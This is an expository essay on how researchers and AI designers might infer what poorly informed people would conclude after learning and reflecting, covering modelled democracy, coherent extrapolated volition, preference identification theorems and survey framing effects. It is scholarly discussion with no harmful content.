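# Predicting What Poorly Informed People Would Conclude on Reflection

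## What it means to predict a reflective verdict

Predicting a person's reflective verdict means estimating, from what the person says and does now, what they would judge about a question after learning more and thinking it over. Political scientists do this when they estimate how a public would vote if it knew more. Some philosophers rely on the same idea when they define what is good for someone as what that person would want with full knowledge. A few proposals would use such estimates to make decisions. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) outlines a scheme in which everyone could still vote, but a statistical model would use the votes to estimate how an informed public would have voted, and that estimate would decide the outcome. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better,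 where those wants agree.

Yudkowsky introduces his proposal with an example in which one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A anyway has not helped him much. Fred's choice conflicts with his wish because he lacks one fact. Yudkowsky gives several ways of saying what goes wrong if Fred gets box A: Fred will be disappointed when he opens it; he will predictably look back and wish he had picked box B; he wanted whichever box held the diamond; and he would have chosen box B had he known where the diamond was. These all amount to the same thing here, which is a large part of why the case seems to need no theory.

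The case is also easy because the helper knows what Fred wants and which fact he lacks, and because Fred will want a diamond just as much after he learns where it is. The helper can therefore separate Fred's values from his beliefs, replace the beliefs with better ones, and run the decision again. Yudkowsky later described this simple procedure in a comment on a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote. The same procedure works for someone who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water.

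An *idealization* is a specified improvement in a person's knowledge and thinking. It covers what they learn, how and for how long they think it over, and what about them stays fixed. For Fred, the idealization is one sentence about a box. The *reflective verdict* is the judgment the person would reach after that improvement. The *modeler* is whoever designs the inference, whether a researcher, an institution or an AI system. A *low-information person* lacks facts, concepts or experience that bear on the question being decided. The term doesn't refer to intelligence, and on most policy questions it covers most people.

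### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Suppose a pollster asks Ruth whether a public health service should pay for an expensive drug that extends the lives of people with terminal cancer. She has never had a reason to look into the question, and she says yes.

Ruth may think the drug adds years of life when it adds about ten weeks. This case is still similar to the boxes, since the modeler can correct the number. But nobody has told the modeler Ruth's goal. The correction would probably change her yes to a no if she wants patients to live much longer, but ten weeks may be enough if she wants the state not to abandon dying people.

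Gaps of this kind can at least be studied by experiment. In *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk call a vote correct if the voter would have cast the same vote with full information. They describe an earlier experiment in which people voted in a mock presidential primary, then received complete information about two of the candidates and had the chance to switch. About two-thirds kept their vote. The subjects judged for themselves whether they had made a mistake, and the information they had lacked could fit in a briefing.

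A missing concept is worse. Suppose Ruth has never met the idea of opportunity cost, which here means that money spent on this drug from a fixed budget can't be spent on other patients. She then has no opinion about the trade-off, not even a mistaken one. The modeler can't find out her view by asking, because he or she would have to explain the idea first, and Ruth's answer may depend on whether the example is a delayed hip operation or an understaffed neonatal ward.

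Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example with another version of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Someone wants his opinion on the code of a safe AI. To form one, Fred would need to learn whole disciplines unknown to his people, acquire new skills, and answer moral questions he doesn't know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks that a crash course would take years and that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. He also asks whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

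Ruth may also lack relevant experience. If she has never been seriously ill or sat with someone dying, she can read that patients value the extra ten weeks without knowing what those weeks are like. The philosopher David Sobel, whose objections crazy88's post discusses, holds that some lives can only be evaluated by living them. If he is right, a briefing can't make up for the experience Ruth lacks.

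Poorly informed people can also have experience that well-informed people lack. Ahlstrom-Vij considers the objection that tests of political knowledge measure technical knowledge (who holds which office, what a legislature can do) and miss what it is like to go hungry for days or to face racism. He replies that his model holds income, race and similar characteristics constant, so the predicted voter keeps whatever experience goes with them and gains technical knowledge. This seems a fair answer for experience Ruth already has, if that experience goes with her demographic profile, but not for experience she lacks. A neighbor of the same age, income and religion may have nursed a husband through cancer, and a model based only on the profile can't distinguish the two women.

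Finally, Ruth may lack only time to think. She believes that nobody should put a price on a life, and also that a health service should do as much good as it can with the money it has. She has never noticed that these beliefs conflict here. An hour's thought would show her the conflict, but the beliefs themselves don't determine how she would resolve it. She might drop one of them or find an exception, and her choice could depend on which argument she hears first. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes a person who is bent on revenge against a rival family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. In both cases reflection changes the goal itself, so we can no longer predict the verdict by keeping the person's values and changing only their beliefs.

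### The circularity

Ruth's current knowledge is $k_0$, and $k_1$ is what she would know and have thought through under some idealization. A model of Ruth, $m$, is a rule that gives her answer at any state of knowledge. Everything she has told the pollster bears on $m(k_0)$, but the modeler wants $m(k_1)$. Suppose that in one model Ruth cares most about not abandoning the dying, while in another she cares about years of life and has the number wrong. Both models predict her yes at $k_0$, but they give opposite answers at $k_1$.

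*Identification* is the question of whether unlimited data would single out one answer. Repeating the pollster's question forever would not do so here, because people answer it in ignorance and their answers fit more than one reflective verdict. To get a single verdict, the modeler adds an idealization and assumptions about which model of the person is right. The result therefore depends partly on the modeler's choices. This is circular because the aim was to learn what Ruth would think, not what the modeler thinks, yet the modeler must first decide what counts as knowing more and thinking well.

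Any inference from behavior to preference requires some assumption. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives the extreme case. Someone indifferent among all options might choose anything, so complete indifference fits every possible record of choices, and an observer can learn something only by restricting in advance which preferences to consider. The restrictions that cause trouble here are *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and observed behavior cannot establish them. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that without such assumptions nobody can learn both an agent's preferences and how rational it is by observing it.

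Ahlstrom-Vij is open about making choices of this sort. His preferred model holds party, religion and union membership fixed while raising a voter's knowledge, because he considers these part of a person's political self. It leaves out authoritarian dispositions, although they predict political views very well, because including them would assume that information doesn't affect how such dispositions are expressed. These reasons are sensible, but they are partly about what makes Ruth the same person after she has learned a great deal, which her survey answers don't settle. Arbital likewise concedes that even the phrase "know more" seems value-laden.

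The modeler's choice of idealization does not always affect the predicted verdict. Fred of the Islets does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but Yudkowsky is surely right that Fred would not want anyone to build an AI that tiled the solar system with paperclips. Any halfway reasonable idealization gives that verdict. More kinds of data also help. The modeler can ask Ruth how much longer she thinks patients live on the drug, look at people like her who know more, or inform her and see what she says. Each method requires its own assumption, such as that the better-informed people really are like her, but some of these assumptions are much easier to believe than others.

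The circularity would remain even if the predictions had no noise. More data will correct for random errors, such as Ruth sometimes ticking the wrong box by accident. *Preference Identification* (2018) works out conditions under which more observed choices make the error in an estimated preference as small as one likes. But polling Ruth every week for a year would only yield an excellent estimate of what she says when she believes that the drug adds years.

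The circularity also differs from the claim that ignorant people have no authority over values, or no right to rule. Ahlstrom-Vij traces that claim from Plato through John Stuart Mill, who wanted extra votes for the educated, to Jason Brennan, who would restrict voting to citizens who can show competence. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that voting on a medical decision would be stupid, but he separates whether it is sensible to defer to a doctor from whether the doctor has a right to decide. A modeler can reject every version of rule by the knowledgeable and still face the circularity in full. The problem is most acute for a modeler who wants Ruth's own values to settle the matter, because someone who thought her values counted for nothing would have no reason to predict her verdict.

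### Origins and motives

The best-known formulation in democratic theory is Walter Lippmann's from 1955, which *Realizing the public interest* quotes. Lippmann presumed the public interest to be what people would choose "if they saw clearly, thought rationally, acted disinterestedly and benevolently." This standard requires more than information, since a well-informed and clear-headed voter who looked after only herself would not meet it.

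Robert Dahl's version concerns the individual citizen. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, quote his 1989 criterion of "enlightened understanding", under which each citizen should have adequate and equal opportunities to discover and validate, in the time available, the choice that would best serve that citizen's interests. Dahl thus assumes that such a choice exists and that a citizen may not yet know it. But he wants citizens to have the opportunity to find it themselves, and O'Flynn and Sood tie this to the principle that each person is the best judge of their own interest. Someone else's forecast, even if accurate, does not obviously meet that standard.

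Moral philosophers had a similar idea much earlier. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered whether a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Later theories identify a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would advise.

The practical reason to predict a reflective verdict is that becoming informed takes time and voters gain little from it. If Ruth spent a week comparing drug-funding rules, her vote would be better informed but would almost certainly not change the result. Lau and colleagues write that people lack the time and energy to pay much attention to politics, and that the stakes for the individual in mass politics are almost always low. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) observe that most people think and know little about politics, and they doubt that this will change much for the public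 as a whole.

One could pay people to learn instead of predicting what they would think. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, design a scheme in which participants bet on the results of a survey or vote before taking part in it, with rewards for accuracy large enough to make learning about the options worth the effort. With an unlimited budget, the scheme can recover the average value that a population would place on a new product once people understood it, at least when participants settle into a favorable pattern of behavior. For other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price, the economists prove that no scheme, whatever its budget, can guarantee results even as accurate as those of a planner who knew the participants' initial beliefs and asked them nothing, because participants may settle into an unfavorable pattern. They also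 assume that each person can learn their own value with a finite amount of effort, which is reasonable for a product but harder to grant for Fred of the Islets, whose possible future selves disagree.

Nor can everyone deliberate about everything. O'Flynn and Sood write that an informed judgment requires knowing, among other things, the relevant facts on all sides, the evidence for predictions about each option, the effects on oneself and others, and other people's preferences and their reasons for them. They compare this with a discussion group of 20 people that has five hours to cover several issues. Dividing the time equally gives each person 15 minutes, and they think ten is more realistic.

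### From Ruth's answer to a predicted verdict

The inference has several steps. To *interpret* is to decide what Ruth's yes shows about her values and her beliefs. To *idealize* is to specify what she learns, how and for how long she thinks, and what about her stays the same. To *estimate* is to work out what she would then say.

Researchers estimate reflective verdicts in several ways. In *imputation*, they assign uninformed people the opinions that a statistical model predicts for similar informed people. The *information effect* is the estimated difference between the opinion people report and the one they would hold if informed. A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample before and after its members receive balanced briefings and discuss the issue. *Deliberative Distortions?* describes the purpose of deliberation as moving people's attitudes toward those they would hold with unlimited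 information, given their own values and interests. More recently, researchers have used *persona agents*, which are language models instructed to answer as a person with a given profile.

The last step is to *test* the estimate by comparing it with what people conclude when they actually learn more, and by changing the modeler's assumptions to see whether the predicted verdict changes. If Ruth's predicted answer flips when the modeler allows her a month of reflection instead of a weekend, or holds her party fixed but not her religion, then the result depends on that choice, and anyone who plans to act on the prediction needs to know that.

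## Why behavior alone does not separate values from beliefs

To work out what Ruth would conclude with better information, we first have to interpret what she does now. Suppose her town must choose between two zoning plans, A and B, exactly one of which will lower house prices. Over many surveys, Ruth picks A 70% of the time. Let $v$ be the value she places on lower prices, which is positive if she wants prices to fall and negative if she wants them to stay up, perhaps because she owns a house. Let $q$ be the probability she assigns to A being the plan that lowers prices, so she assigns $1-q$ to B.

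Plan A is then worth $vq$ to her and plan B is worth $v(1-q)$, a difference of $v(2q-1)$. In a standard model of imperfect choice, called Boltzmann rationality, people pick better options more often but not always. The log-odds of picking A equal the difference in worth:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=v(2q-1)$$

A 70% rate makes the left side about 0.85. If $q$ is 0.9, then $v$ is about +1.06, so Ruth wants lower prices and expects A to deliver them. If $q$ is 0.1, then $v$ is about −1.06, so she wants high prices and expects A to protect them. Her survey answers are the same in both cases.

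Now suppose that A in truth has only a 10% chance of lowering prices, and Ruth learns this. If she wants lower prices, she will now pick A 30% of the time. If she wants high prices, she believed this already and will go on picking A 70% of the time. Other beliefs fit the original answers too:

| Ruth's belief $q$ before learning | Value $v$ that fits her 70% | How often she picks A once informed |
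| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | +1.06 | 30% |
| 0.6 | +4.24 | 3% |
| 0.4 | −4.24 | 97% |
| 0.1 | −1.06 | 70% |

If $q$ can take any possible value, the 70% figure rules out only forecasts between about 34% and 66%. So even with this very simple model and no sampling error, we cannot tell from Ruth's answers whether she would mostly favor or mostly oppose A.

If $q$ is exactly 0.5, the right side of the equation is zero and Ruth picks A half the time whatever $v$ is, even if she cares about house prices more than anything else in local politics. It is especially easy to mistake an even split like hers for indifference when people have little information, because someone with no idea which policy serves her goal can't express that goal by choosing between them.

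### Measuring the beliefs

Economists have the same problem with ordinary choice data. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have read this as a preference for fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two sets of values (one selfish, one that gives both players' payoffs equal weight) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, including selfish proposers who expect the other player to reject low offers.

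To infer people's values from their behavior, economists usually assume that people's beliefs are correct. Manski finds this implausible, since a teenager who wonders how much a degree will earn them faces a question that labor economists still argue about. The assumption can also distort the values a researcher infers. If teenagers ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, but the researcher assumes they take it into account, the researcher may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

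The assumption is even worse for predicting reflective verdicts, because it fixes the answer in advance. If the modeler sets $q$ to the true value of 0.1, the equation gives $v=-1.06$, and the forecast is that Ruth will keep picking A 70% of the time. Because the model assumes her beliefs are already correct, the predicted effect of information is always zero.

Manski proposes asking people for their beliefs as numerical probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked survey respondents for the chance that they will lose their job, become victims of crime or earn a given income. If Ruth says that A has a 90% chance of lowering prices, her values are the only remaining unknown, and the modeler can solve for them.

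This is probably the most useful practical advice in this literature, but it has limits. Manski thinks people's beliefs may be too vague for a single number, and suggests eliciting ranges. If Ruth says "somewhere between 40 and 90%", the range includes 50%, so the modeler still doesn't know whether $v$ is positive or negative. The modeler must also ask about the right goal. Ruth may pick A because her sister helped to draft it, in which case her beliefs about house prices don't affect her choice.

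Choices can separate values from beliefs if the researcher controls what is on offer. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that, within its model, choices over a rich enough set of bets determine both what people value and how their beliefs are distributed. The researcher first offers choices between options whose outcomes don't depend on the unknown fact, which reveal how much a person values each outcome. The next choices are between a bet on the fact and options of known worth. Ruth might choose between $100 if A turns out to lower house prices and a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of $100, and the lottery odds at which she switches reveal $q$. But the method requires that $100 be worth the same to Ruth whichever plan works, and polls and elections don't offer people bets of this sort.

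### Adding biases

So far Ruth has had only values, beliefs and some random noise. Real people also procrastinate and give in to temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. It watches a simulated person walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. A bundle $\theta$ describes the person: how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how noisy their choices are, how strongly they favor rewards that are close at hand, and whether they foresee that they will be tempted. If $a_{0:T}$ are the observed steps, Bayes's rule gives

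$$P(\theta\mid a_{0:T})\propto P(a_{0:T}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The probability of a description after seeing the walk is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the walk if the description is true. Researchers have to supply the prior. Evans and colleagues spread it evenly over a bounded range for each component.

In one case the person reaches the Vegetarian Cafe by a needlessly long route. They may be avoiding a donut store that would have tempted them. But the route also leads toward a Noodle Shop that is closed, so perhaps they wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. As with the zoning plans, whether the behavior is evidence of a value depends on what the person believed. The walk is good evidence that they like noodles a lot if they strongly expected the shop to be open, but without that expectation it is no evidence of how much they like noodles.

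Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 71 people saw either the long walk or one that ended at a donut store and wrote their own explanations. Their three most common explanations were also the three that the program scored highest. In another, 50 people saw someone eat at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, because taking the long way round suggests that someone is avoiding temptation. Of the human judges, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe. A version of the program that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts.

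The 54% figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it doesn't rule out an even split among the judges. The comparison also measures agreement with other people's guesses, and Evans and colleagues list a better standard as a priority for later work. For a modeler, it matters more that adding one bias to the program reversed the inferred preference with no change in the data.

### Any values fit any behavior

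Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of data about a person's behavior would settle which biases the person has. They describe a person by a *reward function* $R$, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. The resulting behavior is the *policy* $\pi$, a list of what the person would do in every situation, so $p(R)=\pi$. They assume that the modeler knows the whole policy, so the result does not depend on missing data or sampling error.

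The proof uses a planner $p$ that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$, so $p(R)=\pi$ for any reward function $R$. Whether Ruth wants lower house prices, higher house prices or something unrelated to housing, some planner produces exactly her behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three explanations that fit any policy and that nobody would accept:

- Ruth wants nothing, and her planner outputs her behavior regardless.
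- Ruth gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she is perfectly rational.
- Ruth gets a reward of −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the worst action.

Applied researchers can also assume, without noticing, that Ruth wants whatever she does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Ruth's reward is then $\ln 0.7$ for A and $\ln 0.3$ for B. These rewards fit her answers perfectly, but they also predict that she will pick A 70% of the time whatever she learns about house prices. Reward functions that fit equally well in one environment can therefore give different forecasts in another.

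These explanations look silly, but a preference for simplicity, which scientists often use to reject contrived hypotheses, does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any planner and reward function that fit the behavior will produce the policy when the planner is applied to the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each of the silly explanations consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so its length is close to that minimum.

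The same reasoning applies to a more troubling account of Ruth, which reverses the sign of her values and makes her planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives. The two changes cancel, so this account predicts the same behavior as the correct one. It is only a few characters longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether Ruth wants lower prices or wants higher prices and reliably acts against her own wishes.

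These results hold for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as picking the largest number from a list, are short to write. One could design a language in which the results fail. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is longer than the silly ones, because a sensible account of a person must quantify their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the reversed-sign result is enough to show that behavior alone does not separate values from beliefs.

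### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from predicting behavior. Since the policy covers every situation, Armstrong and Mindermann's modeler already knows what Ruth would say after a month of balanced briefings, a month of propaganda, or coercive brain surgery. But the policy doesn't show which of these answers expresses her values. Everything she would ever do is consistent both with the propaganda overriding her preferences and with her being a rational person whose preferences depend on whether she has heard it.

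So even a modeler who could watch Ruth under every possible treatment would have to separate her values from everything else to decide which treatment counts as informing her.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions, plus enough data, would be sufficient to infer values. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of such assumptions. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing, which is so obvious that nobody would think to write it down. Another, which people could reasonably dispute, is that moral values outrank matters of taste when the two conflict. Gorman and Armstrong think that a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

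Looking inside the person might also help, because the theorem concerns only behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and stays in. She may want his money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. We could tell these apart if we could see whether the procedure in her head used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

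### People seem to manage it

People mostly agree when they interpret each other. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem still matters in practice because it applies to people too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. This seems right, and it is partly good news, since a modeler could try to find and use those assumptions.

But people don't agree about everything. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. People probably agree most about lunch and least about politics, where they often think the other side is either misinformed or has bad values.

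Recent work is more optimistic about how much structure a modeler can use. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) presents human values as rationally connected, so that some can be inferred from others. But it ends with an unanswered question about a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe it is nearly harmless. Should an AI help them get what they want, or what they would want with accurate beliefs? *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering people's values in fine detail using only their choices in social games. In such games, the experimenter normally sets the payoffs and shows them to the players, which removes much of the doubt about what the players think their choices will do. A modeler who studies opinions about zoning or drug funding doesn't have this advantage.

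### Learning the biases from data

A modeler could also learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around small grids with rewards and penalties on some squares. Some were shortsighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to temptation. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned, used it to infer what they wanted, and measured how much of the available reward someone acting on that inference would obtain.

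When the network learned the planner and the rewards together, it scored 86.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 67.0% from assuming perfect rationality and 79.7% from assuming Boltzmann rationality. But Shah and colleagues had started the network off as a near-perfect planner, on the assumption that people are roughly competent. Without that starting point the average fell to 2.6%, so the method still depended on the assumption of competence, which the data could only refine.

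Shah and colleagues also tested a method that learns a person's biases from tasks where the researcher already knows what the person wants, and it scored 89.5%. Something similar might work for Ruth, since we know fairly well what she wants when she compares prices in a supermarket. But she would have to make the same kinds of mistakes about zoning as she does when shopping, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Ruth's shopping is also unlikely to reveal what she believes about zoning.

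### How much a small mistake costs

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model can cause a large mistake in the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, in the worst case, someone could behave almost exactly as the model assumes while the inferred values are very wrong. This result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions. But their proof requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the researcher happened to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice.

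There is a reassuring bound under the extra condition that $c$, a measure of how sharply the probability of a person's choices depends on their values, stays above zero. The expected squared error in the inferred values is then at most $2/c$ times the average mismatch between the assumed and the actual behavior.

Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then inferred the pad's position from how the players flew. The inference improved as the researchers' model came closer to how people actually flew, with no sign that a small error in the model ruined it. This is encouraging, though the unknown "value" was a single number that the experimenters knew and could check the inference against.

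The bound is much weaker for people with little information. In the zoning example, $c$ can be no larger than $(2q-1)^2\,P(A)\,P(B)$. With a 70% rate for A, the multiplier $2/c$ is at least 15 when $q=0.9$, but at least 950 when Ruth has little idea which plan serves her goal ($q=0.55$). The equation shows the same weakness, since if the modeler thinks Ruth's belief is 0.55 when it is really 0.45, the inferred value is about +8.5 when it should be −8.5. Hong and colleagues also say openly that they assume identification, but for Ruth identification is the main difficulty.

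Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object to using squared error to compare two sets of values, because the sets can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite order, as $v=+0.01$ and $v=-0.01$ do. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when both sets rank every policy the same way. They show that even the slightest error about how much a person discounts the future, or how they think actions lead to outcomes, can leave the inferred values about 0.5 away from the true ones, a distance at which the two are almost unrelated.

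Large stakes can cancel out and leave no trace in behavior. Suppose Ruth believes a coin is fair and would gain 1,000 from heads and lose 1,000 from tails. The toss is worth nothing to her, so she neither seeks nor avoids it. If the chance of heads were 51%, the toss would be worth 20, which might outweigh everything else she cares about. A modeler who gets the odds slightly wrong can therefore badly misread her values, while misjudging how noisy her choices are does not cause such a large error.

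The two papers don't contradict each other, because Skalse and Abate ask what a modeler can guarantee across every possible set of values, while Hong and colleagues ask what happens in more typical cases. Skalse and Abate grant that ruling out strange values in advance might avoid some of their results, provided the person's true values aren't ruled out too. Ruling out strange values seems fine for landing a spacecraft, but for a contested political question, deciding which values are too strange to consider is itself a normative assumption.

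### Whether there is a preference to find

So far we have assumed that Ruth has a definite value $v$ and that the difficulty is finding it. The political scientist Larry Bartels doubts this in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (2003), where he argues that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". They have real values and beliefs, but these aren't complete or coherent enough to yield one answer to a policy question, so the question's wording determines which attitudes come to mind.

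Bartels's most striking evidence comes from American surveys in the mid-1980s that asked random groups about the same programs under different names. Only 20–25% said the country spent too little on "welfare", but 63–65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". In the 1970s, 44–48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. Bartels sees no sensible way to decide which figure in each pair is the public's true opinion.

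Inconsistent answers don't prove that people lack preferences, because noise can make answers disagree even when the preference is stable. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats people's choices and stated valuations as two noisy measures of one stable preference, and derives which combinations of the two are possible under that assumption. But noise is a poor explanation for a 40-point gap between large random groups who answered in the same format, because ordinary noise should affect both groups equally.

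A modeler could instead treat the wording as a distortion. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates a person's underlying priorities from the context-sensitive process that turns them into answers. This separation is reasonable, but it has the same weakness as splitting behavior into a planner and a reward function. Someone has to decide whether the word "welfare" distorts Ruth's view of the programs or brings out something she really thinks about them.

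A group's total choices can look consistent even when no one in the group chooses consistently. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) describes a population in which half the people always prefer chicken to steak, half always prefer steak to chicken, and everyone ranks frogs' legs last. In a second population, half the people pick chicken over steak but switch to steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody in the second population has a consistent ranking, yet both populations order the same dishes in the same proportions from every menu. This match depends on the even split. If 51% ordered chicken and 49% ordered steak whenever both were on the menu, at least 2% of the diners would have to be consistent. Poll percentages alone may therefore not show how many respondents have a stable preference.

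The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a related objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). When economists remove a person's errors to recover their true preferences, they implicitly picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Infante and his coauthors doubt that such an agent exists. If they are right, removing Ruth's mistakes would not reveal a better-informed Ruth with settled views about zoning, and there may be no fact about what she "really" prefers.

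This would undermine attempts to uncover a preference that Ruth already has, but she could still form one by learning and thinking. Her reflective verdict might then depend on how she learned and thought. In one of Bartels's examples, people's answers depended on what they were asked first. In a 1950 survey, 36% of Americans said that communist reporters should be free to work in the United States, but 73% said so when interviewers first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Bartels suspects that most people would find the 73% more legitimate, since the extra question raised a consideration that respondents thought relevant. He then asks which other considerations the interviewers should have raised, given that they could never raise them all.

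## Choosing what counts as ideal reflection

Bartels's interviewers could never raise every relevant consideration, so someone had to choose. A modeler who wants Ruth's reflective verdict on the cancer drug has the same choice to make, along with several others. The idealization isn't specified until the modeler has settled:

- what Ruth learns, which might be only the drug's price and its effect on survival, or might include some sense of what dying of cancer is like
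- the order in which she learns it and how vividly, since a table of survival times and a week on a hospice ward can convey many of the same facts
- how she reasons, for instance whether her beliefs have to end up consistent
- whether she thinks alone or with other people, and with whom
- how long she has
- which of her traits stay fixed, such as her religion or her temper
- whether the improved Ruth decides the question for herself or advises the Ruth who answered the pollster

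Most proposals settle a few of these and leave the rest vague.

### Full information, and advice from a better self

The most developed proposals come from philosophers who want to say what is good for a person. They look beyond what she actually wants because her desires can rest on mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting what is good for them. For example, someone may have no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

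*Full-information* theories therefore count what the actual person would want if she knew more about the world and about what each option would be like. Richard Brandt, who defended such a theory in 1979, asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. On his version, reading the survival table once would not be enough for Ruth.

A fully informed person has different needs from the person she used to be. In an example from crazy88's post, someone who wants to see a movie should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him would already know and wouldn't want to look. Peter Railton's theory avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, quotes his central thought experiment, in which an ordinary person, A, gains full information and unlimited powers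 of imagination and becomes A+. A's good is what A+ would want A to want.

Michael Smith applies a similar idea to every reason for action. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker states this idea as the claim that a person has most reason to do something in a situation because an omniscient, perfectly rational counterpart would do it there, or would advise doing it.

The difference between deciding and advising matters for public questions too. Suppose the health service could give patients one standard treatment plan or let them choose among twelve. An informed Ruth could choose well among twelve, so she might prefer that system for herself. But she might advise the actual Ruth, who will never read about all twelve, to support the standard plan. If people will stay uninformed after the decision, it seems better to predict what their informed selves would advise.

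But the adviser may not be a fair judge of the person she advises. Sobel objected in 1994 that someone who had experienced an almost perfect existence might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be better off dead after a severe brain injury. Such an adviser might see no value in a drug that offers ten more weeks of an ordinary life with cancer. This is mainly a problem for advisers with far more experience than any human could have. If Ruth had read a briefing and visited a ward, she would be unlikely to look down on her ordinary self in this way.

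### Making beliefs fit together

Ruth believes that nobody should put a price on a life, but also that a health service should do as much good as it can with its money. Information alone won't resolve this conflict. John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium* is meant for conflicts like this. A person moves back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure, until the principles and judgments fit together.

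This appeals to a modeler because it sounds like a procedure one could carry out. In his comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky says it sounds like something a computer could approximate. The computer would correct the person's beliefs, as with Fred's boxes, and would also run its model of the person for longer and let the model learn about itself.

But the procedure can end in more than one consistent position. If Ruth gives up her belief about not pricing lives, she will probably say no to the drug. If she keeps it for people who are already dying, and applies her belief about doing the most good to everything else, she will say yes. The first position is simpler, but the second may fit her reactions to particular patients better, and Rawls's method doesn't specify how to weigh simplicity against fit. In physics we can check which trade-off tends to produce true theories, but we can't do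 that for Ruth's values unless we already know which values are right.

### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal covers more of the settings. It asks what people would wish for if they:

- "knew more", as Fred would if someone told him which box held the diamond.
- "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
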